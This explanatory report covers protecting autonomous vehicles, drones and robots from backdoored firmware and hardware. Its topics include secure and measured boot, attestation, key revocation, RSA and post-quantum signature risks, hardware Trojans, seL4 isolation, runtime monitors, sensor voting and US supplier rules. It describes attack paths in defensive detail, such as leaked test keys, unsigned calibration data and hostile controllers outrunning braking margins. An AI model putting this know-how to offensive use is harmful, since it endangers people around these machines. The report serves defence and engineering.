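Comparing hashes at delivery shows which firmware was in the machine that day. If a repair shop replaces the firmware a month later, the buyer will not know unless somebody checks again. Many processors can do part of this check at every start. Secure boot stops the machine from running code that lacks a valid signature, while measured boot lets the code run but keeps a record of it for somebody else to examine.

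### Secure boot, stage by stage

When the power comes on, the processor first runs a small program called the boot ROM. The chipmaker builds this program into the silicon, so nobody can alter it later. The device maker also burns a hash of its public key into the chip's fuses, which it can set only once. On a typical drone or robot computer, three checks follow:

1. The boot ROM loads the device maker's public key and the bootloader, a program that prepares the memory and storage. It compares the key with the hash in the fuses, then uses the key to check the bootloader's signature.
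2. The bootloader checks the signature of the kernel, the core of the operating system.
3. The kernel checks the flight or driving software, and any neural network weights, before loading them.

If a check fails, the machine stops or starts a backup copy. Protection ends at the first stage that doesn't check the next one. If the designers leave out the third step, the machine will start a genuine kernel and then run whatever driving software it finds in storage.

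A flaw in the boot ROM undermines every later check. In 2018, researchers disclosed such a flaw in NVIDIA's Tegra X1, the chip in the Nintendo Switch game console and in the Jetson TX1, a small computer for robots and drones. The flaw let anyone who could connect a USB cable run their own code before the first signature check. NVIDIA could not repair the chips it had already sold.

### Measured boot

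In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one and adds the result to a register, a small protected memory in a security chip or in the processor. Software cannot set the register to a value of its choice. It can only update it by this rule:

new register value = hash(old register value joined to hash of the next component)

Real hashes are usually 256 bits long, but two-digit numbers are enough to show the effect. Suppose the register starts at 0 and each component's hash is a number from 0 to 99. Each new register value is the last two digits of 3 × the old value + the component's hash. In the altered version below, someone has changed the kernel, so its hash is 46 instead of 45.

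| Component | Genuine number | Register | Altered number | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootloader | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Kernel | 45 | 81 | 46 | 82 |
| Flight software | 30 | 73 | 30 | 76 |

The flight software is the same in both versions, but the final value changes from 73 to 76 because each step starts from the previous step's result.

With this toy rule, an attacker could get back to 73 by also altering the flight software until its number was 27. With a real hash function such as SHA-256, finding a replacement that gives the right final value would take far more computing than anyone could do.

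The alteration to the kernel cannot be hidden either, because the bootloader records the kernel's hash before running it. The altered kernel could record a false hash for the flight software, but its own hash would already be in the register. The record is worthless only if the code that takes the first measurement is corrupt.

### Attestation

The register is only useful if somebody who knows the correct value can read it reliably. For example, a technician checking a drone before a flight uses a laptop to send it a random number. The drone's security chip signs this number together with the register value, using a private key that never leaves the chip. The laptop verifies the signature and compares the value with a list of approved ones. Because the number is new each time, modified software cannot pass the check by replaying an old signed response.

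The approved values normally come from the manufacturer. A buyer who can rebuild the firmware can calculate them independently.

Hallyburton and Pajic prefer attestation as a defence for lidars. It would expose firmware that someone swapped after delivery, but not a backdoor that the supplier had included in the approved version. The attestation report also stays the same when a payload starts running, because the machine has been running the same code since it was switched on.

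#### DICE for small devices

A motor controller or a cheap sensor may have no separate security chip. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, designed a simpler scheme for such devices called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine). Each device contains a random secret that only its first start-up code can read. At every start, this code calculates:

firmware's secret = one-way function(device secret, hash of the firmware)

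The start-up code then locks the device secret until the next restart and passes the result to the firmware, which uses that result to derive its signing key. Changing the firmware changes the hash and therefore the key, so altered firmware cannot sign a report as the original, even if the attacker controls every line of it.

A legitimate update would also change the key, so designers usually have a small, permanent layer of firmware run first and derive the device's long-term identity from that layer. It measures the rest of the firmware and certifies a new key after each update.

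### Protect, detect, recover

A machine that stops when it finds altered firmware is safe from that firmware but can't do its work. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), published by the US standards agency NIST as SP 800-193, therefore describes mechanisms for protecting firmware against unauthorized changes, detecting changes that happen anyway, and recovering from attacks quickly and securely.

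*Signed Recovery*, part of a guide to PC firmware, describes how a computer with Intel's security features can recover from corrupted firmware. Signed update files and a feature called BIOS Guard protect the firmware, and another feature, Boot Guard, helps detect corruption. If the computer finds corruption, it can restore its firmware from a signed recovery image, so an attacker cannot permanently disable it.

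AMI, a PC firmware company, explains that the guidelines rate a whole platform by its critical devices. A platform is "protected" if all of these devices meet the protection rules, "recoverable" if all of them can detect and repair corruption, and "resilient" if it meets every guideline. NIST wrote these rules for computers, but they would be demanding for a driverless car. If the designers treat the lidar as critical and the lidar cannot reject unauthorized firmware, the car does not qualify even as "protected", the first level.

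If a backdoor came with the official release, the recovery image will probably contain it too, so restoring the machine from that image would reinstall the backdoor.

### What this means for a sealed machine

Secure boot works without a connection because the machine holds the key it needs. Attestation requires a second party, which for a sealed machine can be a technician at the base or another computer inside the same vehicle. A car's main computer could request a report from every sensor at start-up and prevent the car from driving if one was wrong. But an attacker who had corrupted the main computer could make it accept any report.

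Designers can also make access to the machine's data depend on the check. A security chip can hold the decryption key for a drone's maps and release it only if the register has the approved value. Altered software then cannot read the maps, and this works even when the drone is out of contact.

The last check usually happens when the machine last starts before departure. An underwater robot that runs for three months without restarting therefore ends its mission relying on a three-month-old check. If an attacker exploits a bug to alter code in memory after startup, neither secure boot nor measured boot will detect the change. Some machines can catch such changes by rehashing their running code at intervals.

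#### Revoking a key offline

In its announcement of the guidelines, NIST notes that many owners rarely or never update their devices' firmware. This makes it hard to withdraw a compromised signing key, particularly from a sealed machine, which cannot download a list of banned keys.

If the manufacturer planned ahead, a technician can disable the key permanently by burning another fuse. Some chips have room for the hashes of four public keys and can disable three of them, so the manufacturer can switch to a spare. Many devices also keep a version counter and refuse any release older than the newest they have run. The counter keeps out old releases with known flaws, but a thief with the signing key can give a malicious release a higher number.

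An expiry date takes effect without a visit to the machine, but it works only if an attacker cannot set back the machine's clock. It also blocks the manufacturer's own files unless they carry a newer signature. Most PC firmware ignores expiry dates, so PCs still start even though the certificates that Microsoft issued for Secure Boot in 2011 expired in 2026. But a PC without the replacement certificates cannot accept boot software or lists of banned software signed only with the new keys.

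The operator of a sealed fleet needs a record of which units have had the fuse burned, and has to treat as suspect any unit that was outside its custody before its fuse was burned.

### What passes the checks

Code inserted before signing, as happened at SolarWinds, passes secure boot. It also passes measured boot if the manufacturer calculates the expected value from the same corrupted release.

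#### Data that no signature covers

A program's behaviour also depends on the data it reads, and the signature may cover only the program. *Asset*, a page on threats to PC firmware, lists both code and stored settings among the contents of a computer's permanent memory. In 2020 the security firm Eclypsium reported that GRUB2, a bootloader that most Linux systems use, read its settings from an unsigned file. An attacker who already had administrator rights could add an overlong entry that triggered a bug and ran the attacker's code, while secure boot stayed on and every signature remained valid. Three years later, Binarly found similar bugs in the code that displays a manufacturer's logo at start-up, which an attacker could exploit just by replacing the image.

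The Polish trains are a closer parallel, because Dragon Sector unlocked most of them by changing only stored values. A signature on the program would have been valid both while the trains were locked and after they ran again.

Calibration data is particularly awkward to sign. A factory measures the small errors of each lidar or camera and stores corrections for them in that unit. Because the corrections differ between units, the signature on the shared firmware file can't cover them, and the factory would have to sign a separate file for every sensor.

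A small change to a stored angle could tilt a lidar's whole picture by one degree, making an object 50 metres ahead appear about 87 centimetres too high or too low. A kerb or a person lying in the road could then look like part of the ground. No attack of this kind on a vehicle seems to be publicly documented, and a comparison with another sensor might expose the tilt. According to AMI, the NIST guidelines call for checks on "critical data" as well as firmware, but a manufacturer that follows them still has to decide whether calibration data counts as critical.

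#### Sensors without secure boot

The main computer may check its own software thoroughly and still trust a sensor that doesn't check its firmware. In 2013, Matthew Brocker and Stephen Checkoway of Johns Hopkins University replaced the firmware in the built-in cameras of older Apple laptops so that the cameras could record with their warning lights off. An ordinary program could replace the firmware without administrator rights. In August 2025, Eclypsium showed that two Lenovo webcams, which run Linux, accepted new firmware without checking its signature. Someone who had hacked a PC could plant code in the attached webcam and use it to attack the PC again after the owner wiped the disk. Lenovo released a fix.

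These are office products, and there seems to be no public count of how many vehicle and drone sensors verify their firmware, so a buyer has to ask about each model. On a drone, the flight controller itself may be the weak point. ArduPilot supports signed firmware, but it is optional and the drone's builder has to set it up.

#### Test keys and leaked keys

Even a complete chain of signatures gives no protection if outsiders have the key. In July 2024, Binarly disclosed a failure of this kind, which it named PKfail. The Platform Key is the highest key in a PC's Secure Boot system, and its holder controls the list of trusted signers. AMI had supplied device makers with firmware that contained a test version of this key, labelled "DO NOT TRUST". The device makers were supposed to replace it, but several large ones shipped products with the test key still in place. The private half of one such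 key had leaked in a public code repository, where only a four-character password protected it.

Binarly then offered a free scanner to which anyone could upload firmware. By September 2024 people had submitted 10,095 different images, and 791 of them, about 8 percent, contained a test key. The affected products included medical devices, cash machines and voting machines. People were more likely to upload firmware they already suspected, so the 8 percent is not an estimate for all devices. Manufacturers have released updates that replace the key, but a device will keep the test key unless its owner installs the update.

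The 2023 theft from MSI had a more lasting effect on some products. Binarly found that the stolen data included Boot Guard keys for 116 products as well as firmware signing keys. The hash of a Boot Guard key is stored in the processor's fuses, so MSI cannot replace those keys in computers it has already sold.

### Old RSA keys

An attacker may also forge a signature without stealing anything. Many devices check signatures made with RSA, which is secure only if nobody can split a very large number into its two prime factors. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that an Anthropic researcher used the AI model Claude and idle graphics processors to factor an 896-bit number in September. According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, this took ten days and the equivalent of about 30 years of computing on a single graphics processor. Old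 devices may still rely on 1,024-bit keys, which are not much longer.

In November 2026, cryptographers from Google DeepMind, the University of California San Diego and the French institute Inria published faster attacks on such keys. Antipov (2026) describes both papers in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*. In one, two AI agents repeated a forgery that another group had made in September, using less than a third of the computation. The attack produces a valid signature without recovering the private key.

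This forgery is poorly suited to firmware. The attacker first has to get about 4 billion chosen inputs signed with the same key. At 100 signatures a second, that would take about 15 months, and a manufacturer that signs a few releases a year ought to notice. The attack does not work if the signing device hashes the file itself. It also does not work against a key that the owner has stopped using, because nobody will sign the attacker's inputs.

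Factoring is the more serious threat to old firmware because it requires only the public key, which anyone can read from a device. Antipov cites an estimate of 500,000 to a million core-years (years of work for one processor core) for a 1,024-bit key. The 300,000 cores that DeepMind had at its peak would take about 20 to 40 months. The other paper proposes sharing the preparatory work among many keys, which would reduce the computing needed to factor each additional key by a factor of about 30. Nobody has implemented the method, and the saving comes from a mathematical model.

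The November work therefore makes 1,024-bit keys a worse long-term risk, though it does not let anyone forge old firmware signatures today. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, notes that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. NIST no longer permits new signatures with 1,024-bit keys but still allows people to verify old ones. That is reasonable for a file that has been in a trusted archive since 2010, but riskier for a drone's bootloader, which cannot distinguish an old signature from a recent forgery.

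### Signatures for machines that last for decades

A large enough quantum computer could factor 2,048-bit keys as well. Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* reports that today's machines are still too small and error-prone, but that new results could make the threat arrive sooner. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) estimates that factoring such a key would take about 2,400 logical qubits and slightly under a billion basic quantum operations called Toffoli gates. Engineers have to build each logical qubit from many physical ones to correct errors, so the machine would need far more than 2,400 physical qubits.

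Ordinary computers may also become a greater threat to cryptography. Stone (2026), in *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?*, reports a December statement by US agencies that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies did not name an algorithm and saw no "immediate and widespread threat". There is no public evidence that anyone has broken RSA-2048.

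Designers of long-lived machines have to decide earlier than most. A website can change its signature method overnight, but a boot ROM can only ever use the methods its designers put in it. If a drone from 2026 is still flying in 2045, it will have to reject signatures forged with 2045's computers. Several replacements for RSA exist:

| Method | What its security depends on | Size of one signature | Main drawback for firmware |
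|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 | Factoring | 256 bytes | A quantum computer could break it |
| ML-DSA | Problems about lattices | About 2,400 to 4,600 bytes | Cryptographers have studied the mathematics for less time |
| LMS | A hash function | About 1,800 bytes in one common version | The signer must never use the same one-time key twice |
| SLH-DSA | A hash function | 7,856 bytes or more | Large signatures and slow signing |

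LMS suits firmware better than it suits most other uses. That version of LMS can produce about a million signatures, which is plenty for a product with a few releases a year, and a device only has to calculate hashes to check a signature. However, if the manufacturer restores its signing system from a backup and reuses a one-time key, an attacker may be able to forge a signature. In 2022, the US National Security Agency recommended LMS and a related method for firmware. It told suppliers of national security systems to start adopting them at once, and said those systems should use only quantum-resistant methods for signing software by 2030.

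Signature methods based on newer mathematics can fail unexpectedly. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, another signature method designed to resist quantum computers. No product was using HAWK. For a machine that nobody can update, the risk of such attacks is an argument for signatures whose security depends only on a hash function, or for a boot ROM that requires two signatures of different kinds, so that an attacker has to break both.

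### The chip underneath

Every check so far depends on the processor working as documented. A hardware Trojan, a malicious change to the circuit, could make a chip skip a signature check or grant a program extra privileges, and the software would still have the correct hash.

In 2008, Samuel King and colleagues at the University of Illinois built a backdoor into the design of a working processor by adding 1,341 logic gates, an increase of less than 0.1 percent. A particular piece of network data activated a mode in which the processor ran the attacker's code hidden from the operating system. The researchers used it to log in with a secret password. Reinstalling all the software would not have removed the backdoor, because it was part of the processor.

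The Illinois researchers changed the design, which a careful reviewer could have examined. In 2016, Kaiyuan Yang and colleagues at the University of Michigan presented A2, a Trojan that a factory could add after the designers had finished. A2 contains a tiny capacitor that collects a little charge whenever a nearby wire switches. If the wire switches often enough in a short time, the capacitor fills up and changes a stored bit, giving the attacker's program full control. Otherwise the charge leaks away. The researchers had a chip manufactured with A2 in it, and the ordinary programs they ran on it did not trigger the Trojan.

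#### How people inspect chips

A manufacturer can run test inputs through a finished chip, but this has the same weakness as testing software. It can also measure the chip's power use and timing and compare them with those of a chip it trusts. A large Trojan may show up this way, but the effect of a few extra transistors can be too small to distinguish from the normal variation between chips.

The most direct method is to grind the chip down layer by layer, photograph it with an electron microscope, and compare the pictures with the design. In 2023, Endres Puschner and colleagues tested this on four chips that had a total of 40 small differences from their design files. They found 37 and missed three, all in the most modern chip, which had 28-nanometre features. The latest processors have much finer features, so they would be harder to inspect.

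This inspection destroys the chip. If the Trojan was in the factory's master pattern, every chip will have it and one sample may be enough. If someone swapped only a few chips, the inspector will probably destroy good ones while the altered ones go into machines. The comparison also requires the design files, which a drone maker that buys standard processors will not have.

#### Doubts about the standard tests

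Researchers usually test hardware Trojan detectors on TrustHUB, a public collection of circuit designs with Trojans already in them. *Reflections on Trusting TrustHUB* (Krieg, 2023) examined 83 of its 106 designs and concluded that only three were effective hardware Trojans. To count as effective, a design had to work correctly, do harm that an attacker could deliberately activate, stay hidden during development, and survive the automatic process that turns a written design into a circuit.

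Some failures were obvious. One altered design came with five files that the clean version lacked, including one named "Trojan_Trigger". Krieg reasons that an engineer would notice them at once. Many other designs contained malicious parts that the standard tools could not turn into a circuit.

Krieg's yes-or-no rule is strict, since a single failure disqualifies a design. A suspicious file name does not affect a detector that analyses only the circuit, so some published results may still be sound. A Trojan that disappears before the chip is made is a more serious defect, because a tool that detects it has found something no factory could produce. High scores on these designs are therefore weak evidence that a tool would catch a competent attacker.

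#### Has anyone found one in use?

Krieg wrote in 2023 that nobody had reported a real hardware Trojan attack, and no case seems to have been publicly confirmed since. There have been several suspected cases. In 2008 the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* reported speculation that a hidden off switch in a chip had disabled Syrian radar before an Israeli air strike the previous year, but nobody has produced the chip. In 2012 two British researchers said they had found a backdoor in a chip with military uses, but the manufacturer replied that it was an internal test function.

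In December 2023, Kaspersky reported that attackers had broken into iPhones with the help of an undocumented feature in Apple's processors. Kaspersky thought the feature was probably there for testing or debugging, or by mistake. As with software, the circuit alone does not show why it is there.

Almost nobody grinds down processors to look for hardware Trojans, so the lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence of their absence than it would be for a threat that people routinely test for. But an attacker has little reason to choose the hardest route. Krieg considers altered hardware combined with malicious software more plausible than a Trojan built purely in hardware, and someone who can get malicious firmware signed may not need to alter the chip.

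## Limiting what one compromised part can do

Firmware that contained a backdoor when the manufacturer signed it passes secure boot and attestation. Designers can still limit the damage by assuming that some part of the machine is compromised and restricting what each part can reach.

### Isolation: the hacked helicopter

In 2013 DARPA, the US military's research agency, hired professional hackers to attack the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly itself. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the hackers broke in within an hour through faulty settings and memory errors in other companies' components. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the hackers could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere they liked.

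The helicopter has two main computers. The flight computer reads the sensors and moves the controls, while the mission computer communicates with the ground and runs the camera. The mission computer's software was originally one large program on Linux, so an attacker who got into any part of it could reach the rest, and from there the flight computer.

DARPA's HACMS programme (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) paid for a redesign. Boeing's engineers first put the whole program inside a virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer. This let them split the program into separate partitions, though it added no security. They then rewrote the most important parts, such as the encryption, in a language that rules out common memory errors. They left the camera software on ordinary Linux, in its own partition, and expected it to have flaws. A small operating-system kernel called seL4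 kept the partitions apart and allowed only the messages the design called for.

The hackers then spent six weeks attacking the new version and failed, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. DARPA next gave them full control of the camera partition, but they could not break out of it. In February 2017 they tried again in flight, with two test pilots aboard. One attack simulated hidden code from the camera's supplier. The code tried to change the helicopter's waypoints and send it into forbidden airspace. Another attack came from an infected maintenance device plugged into a USB socket. Neither attack affected the flight.

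This is strong evidence that isolation can contain a supply-chain attack, particularly since the hackers had all the source code and documentation. DARPA goes further, saying the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in the partition. The researchers were more careful, since they had proofs about the kernel and its configuration but only an informal argument that these made the whole aircraft secure.

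The test also placed the hostile code in a part that the designers had already decided not to trust. The flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system with no such proof. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the mission computer isolated the flight computer from the outside world. That isolation protects well against a hacker on the radio link, but not against a supplier who has hidden a date trigger in the flight computer's software.

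DARPA has since applied the tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks, and the US Air Force chose the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, for its first trial of them. Collins Aerospace (2025) has run drone mission software in a virtual machine on seL4.

### What the seL4 proof covers

The seL4 kernel controls access through capabilities, which are tokens that name an object, such as a block of memory, and list what the holder may do with it. A program cannot forge a capability or use an object without one.

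The kernel has about 10,000 lines of C code. The central proof shows that this code can do only what its written specification allows. If somebody added a hidden trigger to the code, the proof would fail unless they had also written the trigger into the specification.

Further proofs build on this one to establish integrity and confidentiality. Integrity means that a component cannot change data unless the system's access policy allows it, whatever the component does. Confidentiality means that it cannot read data without permission. Neither proof shows that the messages a component is allowed to send are true. The hacked camera software could still have sent false data to the program that manages the mission, so the program had to check what it received.

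The proof's assumptions matter most when the attacker may be a supplier. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* states that the proof assumes the hardware works as documented and nobody has tampered with it, so a hardware Trojan could invalidate the result. The proof also leaves out about 1,200 lines of start-up code and, on ARM processors, about 340 lines of assembly language, which people have reviewed by hand. On some processors, the proof also covers the compiled program, so a corrupted compiler like Thompson's could not insert a backdoor into the kernel undetected.

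Another assumption is that devices that write to memory directly, without going through the processor, can't reach the kernel's memory. If they can, a malicious camera chip could overwrite the kernel. Many processors include a circuit called an IOMMU that restricts which addresses each device can reach, but designers have to use it and set it up correctly.

The seL4 proofs apply only to particular processors and configurations, but the list is growing. Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains the proofs, completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit ARM processors in August. In June it verified, for RISC-V processors, a version of seL4 that also limits how much processor time each component can use. Without such a limit, hostile code could use up the processor time that the flight software needs, even if it couldn't access that software's data.

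### The falling cost of proof

Few manufacturers could have afforded a proof like this. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the original effort at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C.

AI has since greatly reduced the work of producing proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Claude started from existing fuzz tests and proved that the tested code would not crash or misuse memory on any input under 64 megabytes. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной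 верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A separate program checks every step, so nobody has to read them.

In November, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026, *AlphaProof Code*) used AI agents to prove that the compiled code of the library behind the messaging app Signal has the security properties its designers intended. The proof is 6.5 million lines long, but people have to trust only the about 26,000 lines that describe the processor and the properties.

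A backdoor could pass the first of these two kinds of proof, because a drone program that turns towards a chosen building on a chosen date need not crash or misuse memory. To rule it out, somebody has to specify where the drone should fly on every date. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that writing specifications has become the bottleneck now that proofs are easy to produce. Engineers can specify a kernel or an encryption protocol exactly, but nobody has an exact definition of a pedestrian in a camera image. For driving software, it is therefore more practical to prove properties of a small program that supervises the large one.

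### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers call this kind of supervision runtime assurance. Crenshaw (2008) traces the best-known design, the Simplex architecture, to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. An advanced controller, which may be a neural network, normally drives the machine. When the machine is about to cross a safety limit, a monitor switches control to a much simpler controller that keeps it safe.

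For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the limit is the distance it needs to stop:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and its brakes take half a second to act and then slow it by 5 metres per second every second. The car covers 10 metres during the delay and 40 while braking. With a margin of 5 metres, the monitor would brake when the obstacle is 55 metres away.

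That margin is enough for an accidental fault but not for a hostile controller, which could accelerate during the half-second delay. If the car can gain 3 metres per second every second, it reaches 21.5 metres per second before the brakes take effect and needs almost 57 metres to stop. The monitor has to allow for the worst thing the advanced controller could do in that time, so it should brake at about 60 metres.

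The monitor does not need any information about the trigger, so the car will still brake at 60 metres whatever activates hidden code in the driving software.

But the monitor depends on a sensor for the distance. If a compromised lidar places every obstacle 30 metres too far away, the monitor will not brake until the obstacle is 30 metres away. Even if the car does not accelerate, it will travel 10 metres before the brakes take effect and hit the obstacle at about 14 metres per second (51 km/h). If the lidar deletes the obstacle, as in the Duke collision, the monitor will not brake at all. Proving that the monitor's code is correct would not help, because the code would be responding correctly to a false distance.

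The simple controller may also be hard to trust, for instance if its supplier will not show the code. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) proposes checking such a controller while it runs instead of verifying it beforehand. Designers must decide when to return control to the advanced controller. In the traditional design it never regains control, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019). This is wise if there may be a backdoor, since the payload could still be running, but it means one false alarm can end a mission.

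### Comparing sensors

A monitor can protect against a compromised lidar if it also receives distance readings from another kind of sensor, such as a radar from a different supplier. The monitor then has to distinguish a false reading from ordinary noise.

Suppose the two readings differ by more than 1.5 metres in 0.27 percent of comparisons when both sensors are working. At ten comparisons a second, a monitor that reacted to every such difference would raise a false alarm about every 37 seconds. If it waits for three such differences in a row, and the errors are independent, it will raise a false alarm about once every two months of continuous driving on average. Waiting delays the alarm by 0.2 seconds, in which the car travels another 4 metres. An attacker can still shift an obstacle by just under 1.5 metres without raising an alarm, but the designers can add that distance to the braking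 margin too.

In practice, successive errors are not independent, because fog or glare can disturb one sensor for many readings in a row. The monitor cannot determine which sensor is wrong, but it can always act on the shorter distance. A compromised lidar then cannot hide an obstacle that the radar detects, but it can stop the car at any time by reporting an obstacle that isn't there.

With three sensors, the monitor can use the middle reading. If the two uncompromised sensors report 60 and 61 metres, the middle reading will be from 60 to 61 metres whatever the compromised one reports. This fails if an uncompromised sensor also misses the obstacle. For example, radar may get only a weak reflection from a plastic barrier. If a compromised lidar then deletes the barrier from its data, the middle reading will miss it even though the camera detects it.

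### Voting and shared suppliers

A system can take a majority vote among computers, just as it can among sensors. If three programs each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail on the same input about three times in a million.

In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment that tested this assumption of independence. Working separately from the same specification, students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million test cases. Most versions failed rarely and six never failed, but two or more failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent. In two of those cases, eight versions failed. Some programmers had made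 equivalent mistakes, and some inputs were harder to handle correctly.

The experiment shows that engineers cannot calculate the reliability of a voting system by multiplying the failure rates of its parts. Separate versions can still be useful, because a majority vote can correct many errors.

Separately written versions could work better against backdoors than against bugs, as long as no supplier or infiltrator contributes to more than one of them. Two honest teams may both misunderstand the same piece of geometry, but they won't both happen to write code that waits for the same secret signal. Three copies of one product don't provide this protection, because the trigger will activate the same code in all of them and the compromised units will win the vote.

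| The three voting units | An accidental bug | A backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one product | Usually affects all three | Affects all three |
| The same source code with different processors and compilers | Affects all three if it is in the source code | Affects all three if it is in the source code, but only one if it is in a chip or compiler |
| Separate programs that share a library | Affects all three if it is in the library | Affects all three if it is in the library |
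| Separate programs and suppliers with nothing in common | May still affect several on difficult inputs | Affects one, and the others outvote it |

The Boeing 777 uses the arrangement in the second row. Each of its three main flight computers contains three different types of processor, each with a different compiler, but all the processors run programs compiled from the same source code.

Sensors from three brands may share a chip or a piece of firmware that none of the brands wrote. A buyer who wants real diversity has to compare the sensors' bills of materials.

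Diversity also costs money that could go into improving one program. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo summarizes Sha's view that the key to reliability is a simple, reliable core, and that dividing resources among several versions can make a system less reliable. This favours the Simplex design for small manufacturers, who can more easily afford to examine one short braking program than to commission three complete driving systems.

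### Limits that software cannot change

A physical interlock prevents a dangerous action mechanically or electrically, whatever the software does. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, relied on software alone for safety checks that earlier models had also made in hardware. Between 1985 and 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, and several died. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had one of the same software errors, but its hardware interlocks prevented overdoses. These errors were accidental, but an interlock works the same way against a deliberate payload.

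A warehouse robot can have a bumper switch that cuts power to its motors on contact, and a robot arm can have metal stops that keep it from swinging into a walkway. Limiting speed is particularly effective because impact energy grows with the square of the speed. A 50-kilogram delivery robot carries about 56 joules at 1.5 metres per second and 900 joules at 6 metres per second. Firmware cannot make the robot exceed 1.5 metres per second on level ground if its motors and gears cannot drive it any faster.

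The protection disappears if the interlock runs on firmware. Many emergency-stop systems now use small programmable controllers, and some of these accept updates. A buyer should ask whether the stop button breaks a circuit or only sends a request to a computer.

Interlocks can enforce only simple rules. A bumper switch is triggered only by contact, which is acceptable for a slow robot but not for a car at 72 km/h. No mechanical stop can detect that a vehicle is heading to the wrong destination.

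### When stopping is not safe

In an aircraft, the simple controller has to keep the aircraft flying. Since 2014, the US Air Force has equipped F-16 fighters with an automatic system that compares the predicted flight path with a stored terrain map. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot does not react, the system rolls it upright and pulls up. The system has saved more than ten pilots, but it depends on correct position data and map data, so code that falsified either could defeat it.

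For a drone, the equivalent of braking distance is the energy it needs to reach a safe place. If it is 10 kilometres from base and flies at 15 metres per second, the return trip takes about 11 minutes. The monitor must take over while the battery still has enough charge for that flight, plus a reserve for wind. It must also read the charge level from a gauge that the attacker does not control. Many batteries report their charge through their own firmware, which an attacker could also compromise.

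The best fallback may change during a flight. Landing at once is reasonable over a field but not over a crowd, and an enemy may capture a military drone that lands whenever its monitor detects a problem. An attacker who knows the rule could cause a false alarm where they want the drone to land. The Little Bird test avoided this problem by having a safety pilot on board who could switch off the autonomous system.

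No backup controller can fly a drone if hidden code in the motor controllers stops all the motors. Designers can reduce this risk on a drone with eight rotors by buying the motor controllers from two suppliers and arranging them so that either group of four can keep the drone balanced. Each of the four working rotors would have to produce twice its normal thrust for the drone to hover, so it would need stronger motors or a lighter load. A smaller drone could carry a parachute released by a separate circuit with its own motion sensor. The parachute would slow the fall, but the drone would drift with the wind and could still come down on a road.

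## Government rules on suppliers and the evidence for them

Governments try to keep suspect parts out of machines in two ways. They can exclude suppliers by country, or let any supplier sell as long as it shows that its products are secure. For cars and drones, the United States relies mainly on exclusion and the European Union mainly on verification.

### The US rule on connected vehicles

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese and Russian technology in connected vehicles, which are road vehicles that communicate by radio with other devices or networks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Connected Vehicles*, a summary by the office in charge, lists three bans:

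- From model year 2027, Chinese and Russian companies, and companies they control, may not sell new connected vehicles in the United States.
- From model year 2027, no manufacturer may import or sell a connected vehicle whose communication or automated-driving software comes from such a company.
- From model year 2030, nobody may import communication hardware from such a company. For parts without a model year, the ban starts on January 1, 2029.

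Carmakers under Chinese or Russian control also may not run commercial services, such as robotaxis, with automated vehicles.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025), names two dangers, data theft and the remote manipulation of vehicles, both of which normally require a connection. The Bureau argues that Chinese and Russian law can force companies to cooperate with their governments' intelligence services. It first considered regulating six vehicle systems, including battery management and driver assistance. After public comments that this was too broad, it kept two, the systems that communicate with the outside and those that drive the car.

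That focus leaves gaps for code that needs no connection. eCFR's *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025) excludes firmware and most open-source software from the software ban, and it does not count parts that only handle sensing, such as lidar and radar, as communication systems. A robotaxi with a Chinese lidar would therefore appear to comply even if the lidar's firmware contained a backdoor like the one from Duke. The rule also exempts software components from before March 17, 2026, unless a company under Chinese or Russian control changes them afterwards. This saves carmakers from replacing old code, but it would also exempt a component that had a date trigger planted in it in 2025.

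The rule exempts vehicles above 10,000 pounds (4,536 kilograms), including most city buses and heavy trucks. Its definitions don't specifically exempt military vehicles, but they cover only vehicles made primarily for public roads, so they don't cover a robot like the S-MET.

Manufacturers must declare each year that they comply. They must also keep records that identify the supplier and author of each proprietary addition to the software, in a bill of materials or some other form. These records do not show what the code does. The Bureau had proposed collecting the bills of materials itself but dropped the idea.

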